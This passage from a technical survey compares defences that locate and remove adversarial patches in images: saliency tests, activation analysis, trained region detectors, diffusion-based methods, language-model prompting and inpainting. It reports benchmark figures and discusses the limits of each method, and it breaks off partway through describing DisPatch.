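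The averaging helps keep the method from marking ordinary edges. Suppose a vertical edge separates an area of brightness 0.4 from one of 0.6. Each block on the edge has a strength of 0.2, but only three of the nine blocks around it lie on the edge, so the average is 0.067. At the finest scale, a lone edge like this reaches the threshold only if the brightness difference is above 0.51. But a pinstriped shirt with one-pixel stripes of 0.4 and 0.6 has a strength of 0.2 in every block, so the method marks all of it. Zhang and colleagues are not very worried about this, because an object detector can find a person without the pattern on their shirt. The same mistake could matter more for a classifier that uses stripes to tell a zebra from a horse.

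Low-contrast patches can avoid this kind of mask, so Zhang and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images. These attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255. The researchers then compared several defences on the object detector Faster R-CNN, adapting the attack to each one. The patch attack put a patch on each person in the INRIA images, while the clothing attack covered a much larger area by putting an adversarial pattern over a person's clothes. The table gives AP@0.5 for people.

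| Defence | Patch, ordinary detector | Clothing, ordinary detector | Patch, adversarially trained | Clothing, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.0 | 0.2 | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 24.8 | 3.9 | 63.3 | 44.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 72.0 | 28.6 |
| Spectral decomposition | 58.8 | 15.9 | 88.0 | 70.1 |

Against patches, the ordinary detector did worse with smoothing than with no defence. Jedi did much better, and even beat spectral decomposition on the ordinary detector. But the attacks may not have been equally strong. The attack on Jedi used approximate gradients, while spectral decomposition faced three attacks designed specifically for it, and the table gives its worst result. Spectral decomposition has a large advantage only when combined with adversarial training.

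Locating the detail seems to be essential. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the wavelets with a Fourier transform, which describes the frequencies of the whole image without their positions, the adversarially trained detector's AP against the patch fell from 88.0 to 55.5, the same as with no mask.

They also attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet with a patch covering 10% of the image. When the target class was "balloon", the attack failed on 32.8% of images with adversarial training alone and on 78.7% with both adversarial training and the mask. For "tench", a kind of fish, the failure rate rose from 56.2% to 99.4%. An attack counted as a failure whenever the classifier did not output the target class, even if it output another wrong label.

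### Parts of the image that drive the label

Pixel measures do not depend on the model, so they can flag a busy texture that has no effect on the label. A saliency map instead estimates how strongly each part of the image influences the model's output. Defences that use saliency maps assume that a successful patch must be among the most influential parts.

Jamie Hayes used such a map in 2018 in a defence called digital watermarking. According to Naseer and colleagues, when the defender doesn't know where the patch is, the method finds the most salient area and processes it to remove its effect. Hayes tested the defence on 400 images with the VGG19 classifier and reported a 12% drop in accuracy on clean images.

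Naseer and colleagues found a larger drop when they ran the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3. Accuracy was 67.7% with a 42×42 patch but only 52.8% without one. In a clean image the most salient area is usually the object, so the defence damages what the classifier needs. A patch in the corner draws the saliency away from the object, so the defence removes the patch instead. Like smoothing, this method failed once Chiang and colleagues designed attacks against it.

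In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) add a test to separate patches from ordinary salient objects. They assume that a patch works on almost any image, so they cut out the salient region and try it on other images.

1. SentiNet calculates a saliency map from the last layers of the classifier, using a method called Grad-CAM. The map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where each Aᵏ is a map of where one learned feature appears, and αₖ is the average effect of that feature on the score of the chosen class.
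2. It marks everything above 15% of the map's maximum.
3. It also makes masks for two other likely classes and subtracts them from the first, which helps to remove real objects from the mask.
4. It pastes the marked region onto 100 clean images and counts how many get the original image's label.
5. It repeats the pasting with random noise in place of the region's content, and records the classifier's average confidence.

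Large regions can cause errors just by hiding what is underneath, so the last step also tests noise of the same shape. A region is suspicious if its content changes many labels but the noise leaves the classifier confident. SentiNet uses clean images to learn which combinations of label changes and confidence under noise are normal, and flags a new image that falls too far outside them.

Chou and colleagues added Brown and colleagues' toaster patch to 400 ImageNet photographs. It fooled VGG-16 on 338 of them, and SentiNet caught 333 of those attacks, or 98.5%. The patch covered about 25% of each image, more than ten times the area of the 32×32 patch in the running example. A region that large is easier to find on a coarse saliency map, so the result may not hold for small patches.

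### Features with unusually high values

Saliency methods trace a label back to the image, but a defence can also look for unusual values inside the network before it produces any output. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) assume that a patch must produce unusually large values in the network's feature maps to outweigh the rest of the scene. Their method, Z-Mask, works with convolutional networks.

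For each feature map, the method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ over clean images. It then scores a new value h as z = (h − μ)/σ. For example, if μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, a value of 5 scores 6.

Natural images also produce isolated high scores. To favour connected areas over these scattered points, Z-Mask averages the scores over large squares and then over smaller ones, multiplying the results as it goes. In a 10×10 square, a single score of 6 among zeros averages 0.06, while a solid block of sixes averages 6.

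Z-Mask combines maps from early and late layers, because early layers show more precisely where the unusual values are, while late layers are better at distinguishing patches from harmless objects. It uses the late map to choose an area and the early map to draw its outline. This step has eight parameters, which Rossolini and colleagues fit using labelled examples. If the average score inside the outline is high enough, Z-Mask covers the area.

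Z-Mask was tested on object detectors and on models that label every pixel of a street scene. The object detection tests included APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches. In the reported results, Z-Mask outperformed local gradients smoothing and a trained masking network. Neither Z-Mask nor SentiNet appears in the main comparisons of Zhang and colleagues or of the Saliuitl paper, so it is hard to say how well they would work against newer attacks.

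### Many thresholds instead of one

All of these methods need a threshold, and one that works well for one image may work poorly for another. In *Saliuitl*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) try 20 thresholds and look at how the marked area changes between them. They assume that a patch leaves a recognisable pattern in this change, even if no single threshold separates the patch from the background.

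Saliuitl sums the feature maps from an early layer of a convolutional network into one activity map. It sets thresholds from 0% to 95% of the map's maximum, in steps of 5%. At each threshold it records four measures, which SpaNN introduced: the number of active positions, the number of clusters they form, and the mean and standard deviation of how spread out those clusters are. A small trained network takes the resulting 80 numbers as input, and its output determines whether to raise an alarm.

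After an alarm, Saliuitl starts at the highest threshold, fills in the marked area and runs the model again. It then lowers the threshold step by step, which enlarges the area. For a classifier, it stops when the label changes or when the marked area would cover half of the image. This procedure depends heavily on the alarm being right, because if a clean image triggers it, Saliuitl keeps filling in the image until the correct label changes or it reaches the limit.

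Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared it with several other defences, including Jedi and Themis. Themis also uses activity in an early layer, but it applies a fixed threshold and searches for the patch with a single square window. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first figure in each cell is the share of successful attacks that the defence reversed, and the second is the share of correct predictions on clean versions of those images that the defence turned into errors.

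| Attack | Saliuitl | Jedi | Themis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One patch | 88.7% / 0.7% | 81.0% / 9.9% | 92.9% / 0.4% |
| Two patches | 85.4% / 0.6% | 67.5% / 10.8% | 17.9% / 0.5% |
| Four patches | 84.4% / 0.9% | 60.3% / 9.2% | 9.5% / 0.7% |
| One triangular patch | 50.7% / 6.1% | 42.0% / 33.3% | 44.2% / 5.0% |

Themis was the best of the three against a single patch when given the maximum patch size, but it nearly stopped working when the attacker used several patches. Saliuitl performed about as well against several patches as against one. It did much worse against triangular patches, possibly because convolutional networks process images in squares.

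Object detectors were harder to defend. For YOLOv2 on the INRIA images, Saliuitl reversed 59.1% of successful single-patch attacks and spoiled 1.5% of clean predictions. Jedi reversed 30.3% and spoiled 45.5%, which again suggests that entropy works poorly for finding patches in busy outdoor scenes.

All of these figures are somewhat optimistic. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried many alarm settings for Saliuitl and reported the best one for each kind of attack, and they tuned the other defences too. An operator has to choose one setting without knowing which attack will come.

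### What the assumptions miss

Entropy depends only on how often each pixel value occurs, not on where the pixels are. A patch made only of black and white pixels therefore has at most 1 bit of entropy, however intricate its pattern. Low-entropy patches are a threat only if they can still fool a model. When Tarchoun and colleagues limited the entropy of their patches, the attack's success rate against a classifier fell from 64% to 8%. But they did this by repeatedly replacing one colour with a similar one, a fairly crude search, and a better optimiser might find low-entropy patches that work.

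Measures of contrast can miss patches with little contrast inside them. Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects against these patches, because a patch with weak wavelet detail must also be a small change to the pixels. Their argument is incomplete, because their proof only shows the reverse, that small changes to the pixels produce weak detail. A plain grey square has no detail inside its borders, but placing it over a white or black background changes the pixels a lot. A plain square is unlikely to be a strong attack by itself, and the high scores of the combined defence suggest that this weakness is hard to exploit.

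Comparing parts of an image with each other fails when the patch's pattern is common in the image or when a harmless object is rare. If an attacker repeats the same pattern across a wall, the image windows that contain it may be similar enough to form a cluster, which *Anomaly Unveiled* would then treat as normal. A single road sign against a clear sky is a natural outlier, but it may be the object the model needs to recognise.

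Saliency maps can point outside the patch, as Karmon and colleagues' results suggested. SentiNet is also limited because its test only works if the patch fools the model on other images. A patch optimised for a single image, like those of Gu and colleagues, may not do so, and an attacker who can edit that image digitally doesn't need a reusable patch.

Z-Mask and Saliuitl look for unusually strong activity in convolutional networks, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work. Patches may not be detectable this way in transformers, because the shift of attention that Gu and colleagues described need not produce the same large, connected areas of activity.

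## Finding the region with trained models

A trained region detector can learn from data what separates a patch from the rest of an image, so its designer doesn't have to devise a formula for the difference. Some designers train a network on images of patches. Others train one on ordinary images and flag the regions it reconstructs badly. A third approach is to prompt a general-purpose model to find what looks out of place. A network trained on patches may only find regions that resemble those patches, so an attacker could get past it with a patch of a different style.

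### Training on example patches

*Segment and Complete* trains a neural network (a U-Net) to calculate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The training set contains 55,000 images, each with a 100×100 patch optimised to disrupt the object detector Faster R-CNN. A program inserted the patches, so the correct mask for every image is known without human labelling.

All of these patches come from attacks on one object detector, so they probably look similar. The method therefore adds a round of self-adversarial training. The program places a square at a random position, adjusts its pixels to make the U-Net's mask as wrong as possible, and then trains the U-Net to mark that square correctly. These squares are designed without the object detector, to fool only the U-Net, so training on them should help the U-Net recognise patches in general.

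The U-Net's mask may still have gaps, and a step called shape completion fills them. If the defender knows that the patch is an s×s square, the program compares every s×s square in the image with the U-Net's mask and counts the pixels where the two disagree. It covers every square whose count is at most γs², where γ is a chosen tolerance. If the U-Net's mask differs from the true mask by at most γs² pixels, the program is therefore guaranteed to cover the whole patch.

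For the 32×32 patch in the running example, γ = 0.2 gives a tolerance of 0.2 × 1,024, or 204 whole pixels. If the U-Net marks the patch but misses the five rightmost columns, its mask is wrong at 5 × 32 = 160 pixels, so the true square qualifies. Squares shifted left by one to five columns also differ from the mask at 160 pixels and qualify. A square shifted any other way differs at 214 pixels or more. The final mask is therefore 37 columns wide and 32 rows high, covering the whole patch and five columns of background.

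The real patch size is usually unknown, so the program tries several. It starts with a low γ and raises it until some square qualifies, and if none does, it treats the image as clean. The guarantee holds only if the U-Net is nearly right, which nothing ensures, so this is not certified recovery.

The table shows how much each part of the defence contributed when the attacker optimised the patch against both the region detector and Faster R-CNN. The scores are mAP@0.5 on COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and xView, which contains overhead images. Without an attack, the scores were 49.0 on COCO and 27.2 on xView, with or without the defence.

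| Defence | COCO, 100×100 patch | xView, 75×75 patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.4 | 7.1 |
| U-Net trained on fixed patches | 18.7 | 13.6 |
| With self-adversarial training | 40.5 | 17.6 |
| With shape completion as well | 44.0 | 23.0 |

On COCO, training on a fixed set of patches hardly helped against this attacker, and most of the improvement came from self-adversarial training. On xView, the gains were more evenly spread. The full method also worked against circular, elliptical and other patch shapes, although it was trained only on squares. It was less effective when the attacker made smaller changes to the pixels, because the patches were fainter than those in training.

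Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, also label every pixel, but they train against attacks on the whole system. The difficulty is that an untrained region detector gives an attacker useless gradients, so early attacks on it produce poor training examples. Xu and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

1. They optimise patches against the protected model alone, and train the region detector on a mixture of patched and clean images.
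2. Once the region detector starts to work, they optimise new patches against both models at every training step. The mask is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so the attack replaces that decision with a smooth curve when it calculates gradients.

In use, PatchZero enlarges the mask by a few pixels and fills the masked area with the average colour of the dataset. The next table compares its results with those from a perfect mask, which shows how much of the remaining damage comes from failing to find the patch. The first two rows give accuracy for classifiers, and the last gives AP@0.5 for an object detector. RESISC-45 is a set of aerial and satellite images.

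| Protected model and patch | No defence | Perfect mask | PatchZero, attack ignores it | PatchZero, attack targets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 2% of image | 14.4 | 81.4 | 75.6 | 55.5 |
| DenseNet-121, RESISC-45, 9% of image | 3.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC, 120×120 | 10.9 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 60.0 |

With a perfect mask, the ImageNet classifier was almost as accurate as on clean images, so nearly all of the 26-point gap in the top row comes from poor masks. The attack on the object detector was weaker than the usual threat model allows, because the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

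Small gaps in the mask may be enough to lower the classifier's accuracy. In another test on RESISC-45, PatchZero marked 99.8% of patch pixels when the attack did not target it and 98.8% when the attack did, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. Xu and colleagues suspect that leftover pixels at the patch's edge still have some influence. The region detector could also have missed most of the patch in a few images, which would fit the same averages.

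Xu and colleagues also trained PatchZero on patches from one attack algorithm and tested it on patches from two others. ImageNet accuracy was between 67% and 81% in every combination, so PatchZero can generalise across attacks. It did so more easily from subtle patches to conspicuous ones than the reverse. Training on conspicuous patches and testing on subtler ones gave the lowest accuracy, while training on the subtler patches gave at least 77% against all three algorithms. Typical failures included a patch with a texture similar to the background.

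### Patches that look natural

Attackers can use image generators to make patches that resemble a flower or an animal instead of colourful noise. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for training and testing region detectors on such patches. The dataset contains 9,266 images with 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking. The paper's detector, also called NAPGuard, is the object detector YOLOv5 retrained to draw boxes around a single class, "patch".

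Wu and colleagues found that natural-looking patches have about as much fine detail as their surroundings, so a network that relies on differences in detail will miss them. During training, NAPGuard therefore processes each image twice, once as it is and once after sharpening. The sharpened version is x − ∇²x, where ∇²x measures how far each pixel differs from its neighbours. Sharpening adds detail to the surroundings, which makes the patch stand out less. The network minimises

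(1 − α)L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃

where L₁ and L₂ are its errors in finding the patch in the original and sharpened images, and L₃ is the mean squared difference between its internal features for the two. The weights are α = 0.4 and β = 10. The last term pushes the network towards features that don't change when the surroundings become more detailed. In use, NAPGuard also blurs areas with strong coarse detail, which Wu and colleagues associate with natural content.

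On the mixed test set, NAPGuard scored an AP@0.5 of 92.2 for finding patches, compared with 76.8 for plain YOLOv5 trained on the same images. The change in training accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because blurring alone raised the score only to 77.2. The gain was largest on the patches that plain YOLOv5 handled worst, where AP rose from 27.1 to about 88.4.

*Segment and Complete* scored 20.3 on the same test and PatchZero 10.7, and neither found any of the natural-looking patches. But Wu and colleagues did not retrain either of them on the new dataset, which lacks the pixel-level masks they need. The comparison therefore shows that both had learned to recognise a particular style of patch, but not that their designs are worse. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's own AP was roughly half as high on several high-resolution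 datasets as on the INRIA photographs. All these scores measure patch detection, not how well a protected model then performs.

### Training on ordinary images

A defender can avoid depending on a set of patches by training a network to reproduce ordinary images and treating large errors as a warning. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with NutNet, which protects object detectors. NutNet is an autoencoder with only about 5,000 parameters. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

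NutNet divides a 416×416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13×13 pixels and rebuilds each one separately. The patch is a small part of the whole image but fills some blocks almost completely. Lin and colleagues chose this block size after finding that patches in earlier attacks usually had to be at least a thirtieth of the image's height to work. Smaller blocks catch smaller patches but cause more false alarms.

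An autoencoder trained only on clean blocks tends to copy everything, including patches. Lin and colleagues prevent this by pasting random noise of various shapes onto some training images. They train NutNet to rebuild clean blocks accurately and to output noise with mean 0 and variance 1 for the altered ones. NutNet never trains on adversarial patches, but it does train on abnormal examples, which may bias it towards flagging regions that look like noise.

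To make the mask, NutNet marks every block whose average error is above one threshold and every pixel whose error is above another. It then keeps only the marked pixels that lie inside marked blocks. The block test removes isolated errors in clean areas, and the pixel test lets the mask follow the patch's outline.

Lin and colleagues tested NutNet on six object detectors. Under hiding attacks, it raised average AP@0.5 from 49.3 to 72.6. Under appearing attacks, where a lower score is better, it reduced AP from 80.1 to 2.0. The loss on clean images was 0.4%.

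### A diffusion method, step by step

A diffusion model is a much larger network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It learns this by training on images with noise added. If x₀ is the original image, the noisy version at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

where ε is random noise and aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the noise increases. The network estimates ε from xₜ, and rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the original. For example, suppose aₜ = 0.64, a pixel in the noisy image has the value 0.7, and the network estimates its noise as 0.5. The estimate for the original pixel is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5.

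*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects classifiers. It finds the patch using a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained on ordinary images.

1. Shrink the image, which destroys much of the patch's fine pattern.
2. Start again at full size from random noise. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, as in the calculation above.
3. Adjust the estimate so that shrinking it would roughly give the small image from step 1. Add back a little less noise than before, and repeat from step 2 until there is none left.
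4. Compare the restored image with the original, pixel by pixel. Ordinary content usually comes back with small errors, while the patch changes a lot.
5. Calculate a threshold τ = μE + ν, where E is the mean squared difference between the two images and μ and ν are constants. The number of pixels that differ by more than τ is the estimate of the patch's area.
6. Slide a square of that area across the image, and choose the position that contains the most pixels above a second, fixed threshold.

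If 1,024 pixels exceed τ, the square in step 6 is 32×32. DiffPAD then covers the square and fills it in with the same diffusion model.

The formula for τ comes from a proof that the difference between the restored and original images has an upper limit, which grows linearly with the area of the patch. This doesn't prove that the difference itself grows linearly. Fu and colleagues checked by searching for the best threshold on images with known patches, and found that it rose roughly linearly with patch area. These patches came from the attacks of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues, which were also used in the main tests. The diffusion model was not trained on patches, but Fu and colleagues did use some patches in developing the thresholds.

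DiffPAD works well against this kind of patch. On ImageNet, Brown and colleagues' attack cut the accuracy of the convolutional classifier ConvNeXt from 83.9% to 4.7%, and DiffPAD restored it to 82.3%, the same accuracy as on clean images with the defence applied. For the transformer Swin-V2, DiffPAD raised accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 82.1%. The average IoU between the chosen square and the true patch was between 0.80 and 0.87. *Segment and Complete*, in its original form, did nearly as well, with 79.8% on ConvNeXt and 81.1% on Swin-V2. Its training on attacks against object detectors carried over to classifiers, at least for noisy-looking patches.

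DiffPAD assumes a single patch that fits inside a square. Fu and colleagues did not test it on patches designed to look natural. A diffusion model might reconstruct a patch made by an image generator fairly easily, which would make the difference in step 4 small.

An earlier diffusion method, DIFFender, uses text prompts to guide both the search for the patch and the repair. According to Fu and colleagues, it has to generate at least three versions of each image to find the patch reliably, while DiffPAD generates one. On the classifier Inception v3, under a simple attack adapted to the defence, accuracy against Karmon and colleagues' patch was 71.9% with DIFFender and 88.3% with DiffPAD. Fu and colleagues took the DIFFender figure from its own paper, so the two results come from separate experiments. DIFFender is also hard to check independently because its public code was incomplete, and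 Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it.

*Diffbias* (2026) protects object detectors by examining a diffusion model's denoising process as well as its result. It assumes that the model's predictions go wrong differently on a patch than on ordinary content. It samples the most informative denoising steps, combines two measures of how the predictions behave into an "energy" score, and marks areas where the score is abnormal. Examining the process might help with patches that look plausible after reconstruction, if the denoising steps are still unusual. The tests used INRIA, COCO and the printed patches in APRICOT.

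### General-purpose models without patch training

Several recent methods try to find patches by looking for regions that don't belong in the scene. People can often spot such a region, like a bright square in a street scene, without ever having heard of adversarial patches. *PAD* (2024) makes one map of where the content seems unrelated to its surroundings and another of where the image has a different visual character. It combines the two with equal weight, then uses a general-purpose segmentation model, which outlines objects of any kind, to help turn the result into a mask. PAD protects object detectors and needs no training on patches.

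The map of visual character worked better on patches pasted in digitally, and the map of unrelated content worked better on printed ones. This makes sense because a camera applies the same blur, lighting and compression to a printed patch as to everything around it. PAD could do better by weighting the maps differently for digital and printed patches, but a defender would need to know which kind to expect.

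*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes APEX, a method that uses a similar combination. It first draws boxes around possible patch regions to narrow the search. Inside these boxes, it combines a blur map based on mutual information with a map of edges that may mark the patch's boundary, then fills in the result. Wang and colleagues designed APEX for tiny, irregular and well-blended patches, and report that it also works on infrared images.

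SATED, which Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *False Positives Matter*, replaces these maps with a multimodal language model, which processes images and text together. The prompt describes an adversarial patch as a small area, added to mislead a vision system, whose content and style don't fit the scene. It tells the model to

1. search the whole image for candidates,
2. describe each candidate and its relation to the surroundings,
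3. reconsider any candidate that does fit the scene, and
4. give an explanation, along with a box and a point for each confirmed patch.

The segmentation model SAM 2 then turns the boxes and points into an exact mask. None of the models is trained on patches for this purpose.

Jing and colleagues compared five region detectors on photographs of people. The table shows the share of patches each detector found, counting a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it. Ivysaur is a cartoon creature, and P1 is one of a numbered series of patches.

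| Region detector | Ivysaur | Flower | P1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Segment and Complete* | 0.4% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Jedi | 7.1% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| PAD | 56.5% | 55.2% | 71.0% |
| NutNet | 65.2% | 85.4% | 7.7% |
| SATED | 64.7% | 84.8% | 81.4% |

In a separate test with noise patches on street scenes, all five found every patch. Noise patches are evidently easy to find, so good results on them are weak evidence about other styles. *Segment and Complete* was close to useless on the three patches in the table, as its training would suggest. More surprisingly, NutNet, which had no patch training either, found most of the flowers but almost none of the P1 patches. Learning to reconstruct ordinary images evidently doesn't teach a network to detect abnormal regions reliably.

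A detector would find every patch if it marked the whole image, and PAD and NutNet both marked many harmless areas. SATED's masks were far more precise, with an average IoU of 0.77 to 0.90 on these patches, while no other method scored above 0.38.

SATED also did best at protecting object detectors. Against P2, another patch in the numbered series, YOLOv8's AP was 50.9 with no defence, 51.0 with *Segment and Complete*, 74.8 with PAD and 92.6 with SATED. Part of SATED's lead comes from filling in the region better, since the AP was 79.3 when SATED painted the region black instead.

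SATED may be recognising patches for the wrong reason. In two published examples, its explanations mention objects that look "digitally added" or "superimposed" on the scene. That description fits most of the tests, in which the researchers pasted the patches in by computer, but it would not fit a printed patch. On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, SATED reduced the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.25%. *Segment and Complete* achieved 2.17% after training on other patches from the same collection. The attacks rarely worked on these photographs even without a defence. In the 138 that *Segment and Complete* used for testing, a fall from 7.97% to 2.17% means 3 successful attacks instead of 11.

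A more basic limit is that the prompt targets things that don't belong. An attacker might avoid detection by putting a patch where pictures are normal, such as on a poster or a printed T-shirt. A harmless sticker in an odd place could also cause a false alarm.

### Unfamiliar patches and noisy images

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how much worse a detector performs on a patch it wasn't trained on. They applied ten patches to images from ImageNet and COCO. A pre-trained network turned each image into a list of features, which a simple classifier used to decide whether the image contained a patch. The method doesn't locate the patch within the image.

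Each detector was trained on clean images and images with one of the ten patches, then tested on new images with either the same patch or the other nine. The table gives average accuracy. For the unfamiliar patches, it gives the accuracy of the combination that generalised best, a vision transformer with a linear classifier.

| Detector and test | COCO | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 with AdaBoost, familiar patch | 99.3% | 99.0% |
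| Vision transformer with linear classifier, unfamiliar patches | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The test sets seem to have contained equal numbers of clean and patched images, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 77% is well above that but far too low for a useful alarm. The detector that did best on familiar patches did not do best on unfamiliar ones, so a designer who tests only on familiar patches may choose the wrong detector.

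On ImageNet, the transformer detector's average accuracy on the nine patches it had not trained on ranged from 73% to 84%, depending on the training patch. Training on a single patch is an extreme case, and training on a varied collection like NAPGuard's should work better.

Kumar and Agarwal then added three kinds of noise, all absent from training, to the test images. For familiar patches, the accuracy of VGG-16 with a linear classifier fell from 97.8% to 95.9% on COCO and from 97.9% to 94.9% on ImageNet. For unfamiliar patches, the transformer detector lost about 6 points on each dataset. Noise therefore lowered these detectors' accuracy less than a change of patch did. Common ways of varying the training images, such as changing their colours or cutting out squares, made little difference to how well the detectors handled noise or unfamiliar patches.

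Noise did much more harm to the classifiers that such a detector would protect. ResNet-50 labelled 82.7% of clean images correctly, 60.9% of patched images, and 12.5% of patched images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Kumar and Agarwal don't report its accuracy with noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the last drop the patch caused. However, the attack success rate also rose, from 7.0% to 30.3%. That rate is too low to include every wrong label, so it is probably the share of images given the label the attacker wanted. If so, noise made the patches more effective as well as making the images harder to classify.

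## After a region is flagged: reject, cover or fill in

Once a detector has flagged a region of an image, the defence can reject the image, cover the region with a flat colour, fill it in, or replace it with content from a regenerated copy of the whole image. Each response relies on a different assumption about the object behind the patch. The responses also differ in how much damage they do when the flagged region contains no patch, which will usually be the case where attacks are rare.

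### Refusing the image

A defence that rejects an image doesn't have to recover what the patch was hiding, but it does need a fallback. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes such a defence for object detectors, which adds its own patches to the image to probe for an attack. But Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, argue that an alarm doesn't help the detector make a correct prediction. That matters little if a guard is watching the camera, but a program that counts people in stored footage would have no count for the rejected frames.

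### Covering the region

Covering works if enough of the object is still visible and the model ignores the cover. *PAD* fills its mask with black, on the grounds that if the mask is accurate enough, the defence only has to remove the patch's influence. Zheng and colleagues also say that simple methods such as black filling are generally effective.

Jing and colleagues tested this by keeping SATED's patch detection and changing only how the region is filled in. Their classical alternative, the Navier–Stokes method, fills the region from the surrounding pixels without a trained model. In the text-guided version, the language model that found the patch also writes an instruction for removing it, which an image generator then follows. The table gives the AP of the object detector YOLOv8 for detecting people.

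| Patch | No defence | Black | Navier–Stokes | Text-guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OBJ | 56.7 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| P1 | 68.5 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| P2 | 50.9 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| P3 | 51.8 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 91.8 |

These results are compatible with the remark by Zheng and colleagues. Black filling achieved at least two thirds of the improvement that text-guided filling did. The classical method did worse than black filling on two of the four patches. Text-guided filling was always best, leading black filling by 1.5 to 13.3 points.

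A black box can also look like an object. This is a problem in appearing attacks, where the defender wants the object detector to report nothing. Ma and colleagues tested several defences on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, and counted an attack as successful if the object detector reported a false object overlapping the patch. In their published examples, PAD found the patches and painted them black, but Faster R-CNN and SSD still reported objects there. *Segment and Complete*, which also fills with black, raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on SSD from 31.5% to 43.7%.

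### Filling in the region

Filling in assumes that the surroundings reveal roughly what the patch hid. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, made an early case for this approach using traffic signs. They argued that blacking out a patch destroys context the model needs, so a defence should try to recover the original content. Their system uses one network to mark the patch, based on its edges and unusually high feature values, and another to fill it in. The filling network rescales values in the marked area to match the mean and spread of those in a ring around it. It learns to match the original image in both its pixels and the features a VGG19 network extracts.

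Chen and Wei planned to train both networks together on shared early layers, but this worked poorly. They suspect the two tasks conflict, because finding a patch pushes the features towards a yes-or-no answer, while filling it in requires detail. They trained the networks in alternating stages instead.

With patches covering 5% of the image, ResNet-50 labelled 45.1% of signs correctly without a defence, 73.9% with the marked area painted black and 92.9% with it filled in. Filling it using the mean and spread of the whole image instead of the ring gave 87.4%. Filling made a bigger difference here than it did for people in the SATED tests, perhaps because a black shape on a sign can hide a digit or look like part of a symbol.

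The system did less well with the object detector YOLOv4. In a test on 50 images, three attacks cut YOLOv4's mAP from 89 to between 18 and 25, and filling in the flagged regions restored it only to between 44 and 51. Chen and Wei blame the larger images and smaller signs, which are harder to fill in convincingly. They also trained the defence on the attacks they tested it against, and found that it worked much less well on patches with unfamiliar shapes or softer edges.

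*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) compares covering and filling in for classifiers on four datasets. It finds patches much as SentiNet does, by pasting the most salient region into other images. The region is a box that takes up about 20% of the image, while the patches take up only 5–7%, so the defence also hides a good deal of genuine content. The table gives accuracy on attacked images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

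| Images | Covered | Filled in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| ImageNette, 10 of those classes | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| Place365, scenes | 75.1% | 81.4% |
| CelebA, faces of 307 people | 48.1% | 64.6% |

Filling in the flagged region made little difference for ordinary objects. It helped most with faces, but accuracy on faces was still the lowest of the four. A generator can draw a plausible eye that doesn't match the real person's.

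Filling in also depends more on a complete mask than covering does. When Jujutsu hid only a random quarter of the pixels in the box, accuracy on the scenes was 63.4% with covering and 16.6% with filling in. Chen and colleagues explain that the generator uses everything outside the mask as context, which in this case included most of the patch. A defender whose region detector often misses part of the patch may therefore do better to cover the region with a flat colour.

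Filling in a flagged region convincingly can add evidence that was never in the scene. In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024) measured YOLOv5's confidence in the correct class on 403 COCO photographs with one main object, counting a wrong class as zero. Average confidence was 81.1% on the original images and 63.2% with a patch. It rose to 66.0% when *Segment and Complete* removed the patch, 79.5% with classical filling and 84.8% with a diffusion model, which is higher than on the original images.

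Kazoom and colleagues consider it a strength that the last figure is higher than the first, and suggest that the diffusion model often reconstructs an object's features better than the original image shows them. In one of their examples, YOLOv5's confidence in identifying a bear was 87% before the attack and 95% after the repair. But the generator could presumably also raise confidence by drawing a bear's features onto something that only resembled a bear, so a filled-in image is poor evidence of what was in front of the camera.

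### Regenerating the whole image

DisPatch, a defence for object detectors by Ma and colleagues, regenerates the whole image before deciding which regions to replace. It uses a diffusion model already trained to fill in missing areas.

1. Resize the image to 512×512 and divide it into a checkerboard of 32×32 cells, each 16×16 pixels.
2. Erase the white cells and have the diffusion model fill them in from the black ones. Separately, erase the black cells and fill them in from the white ones.
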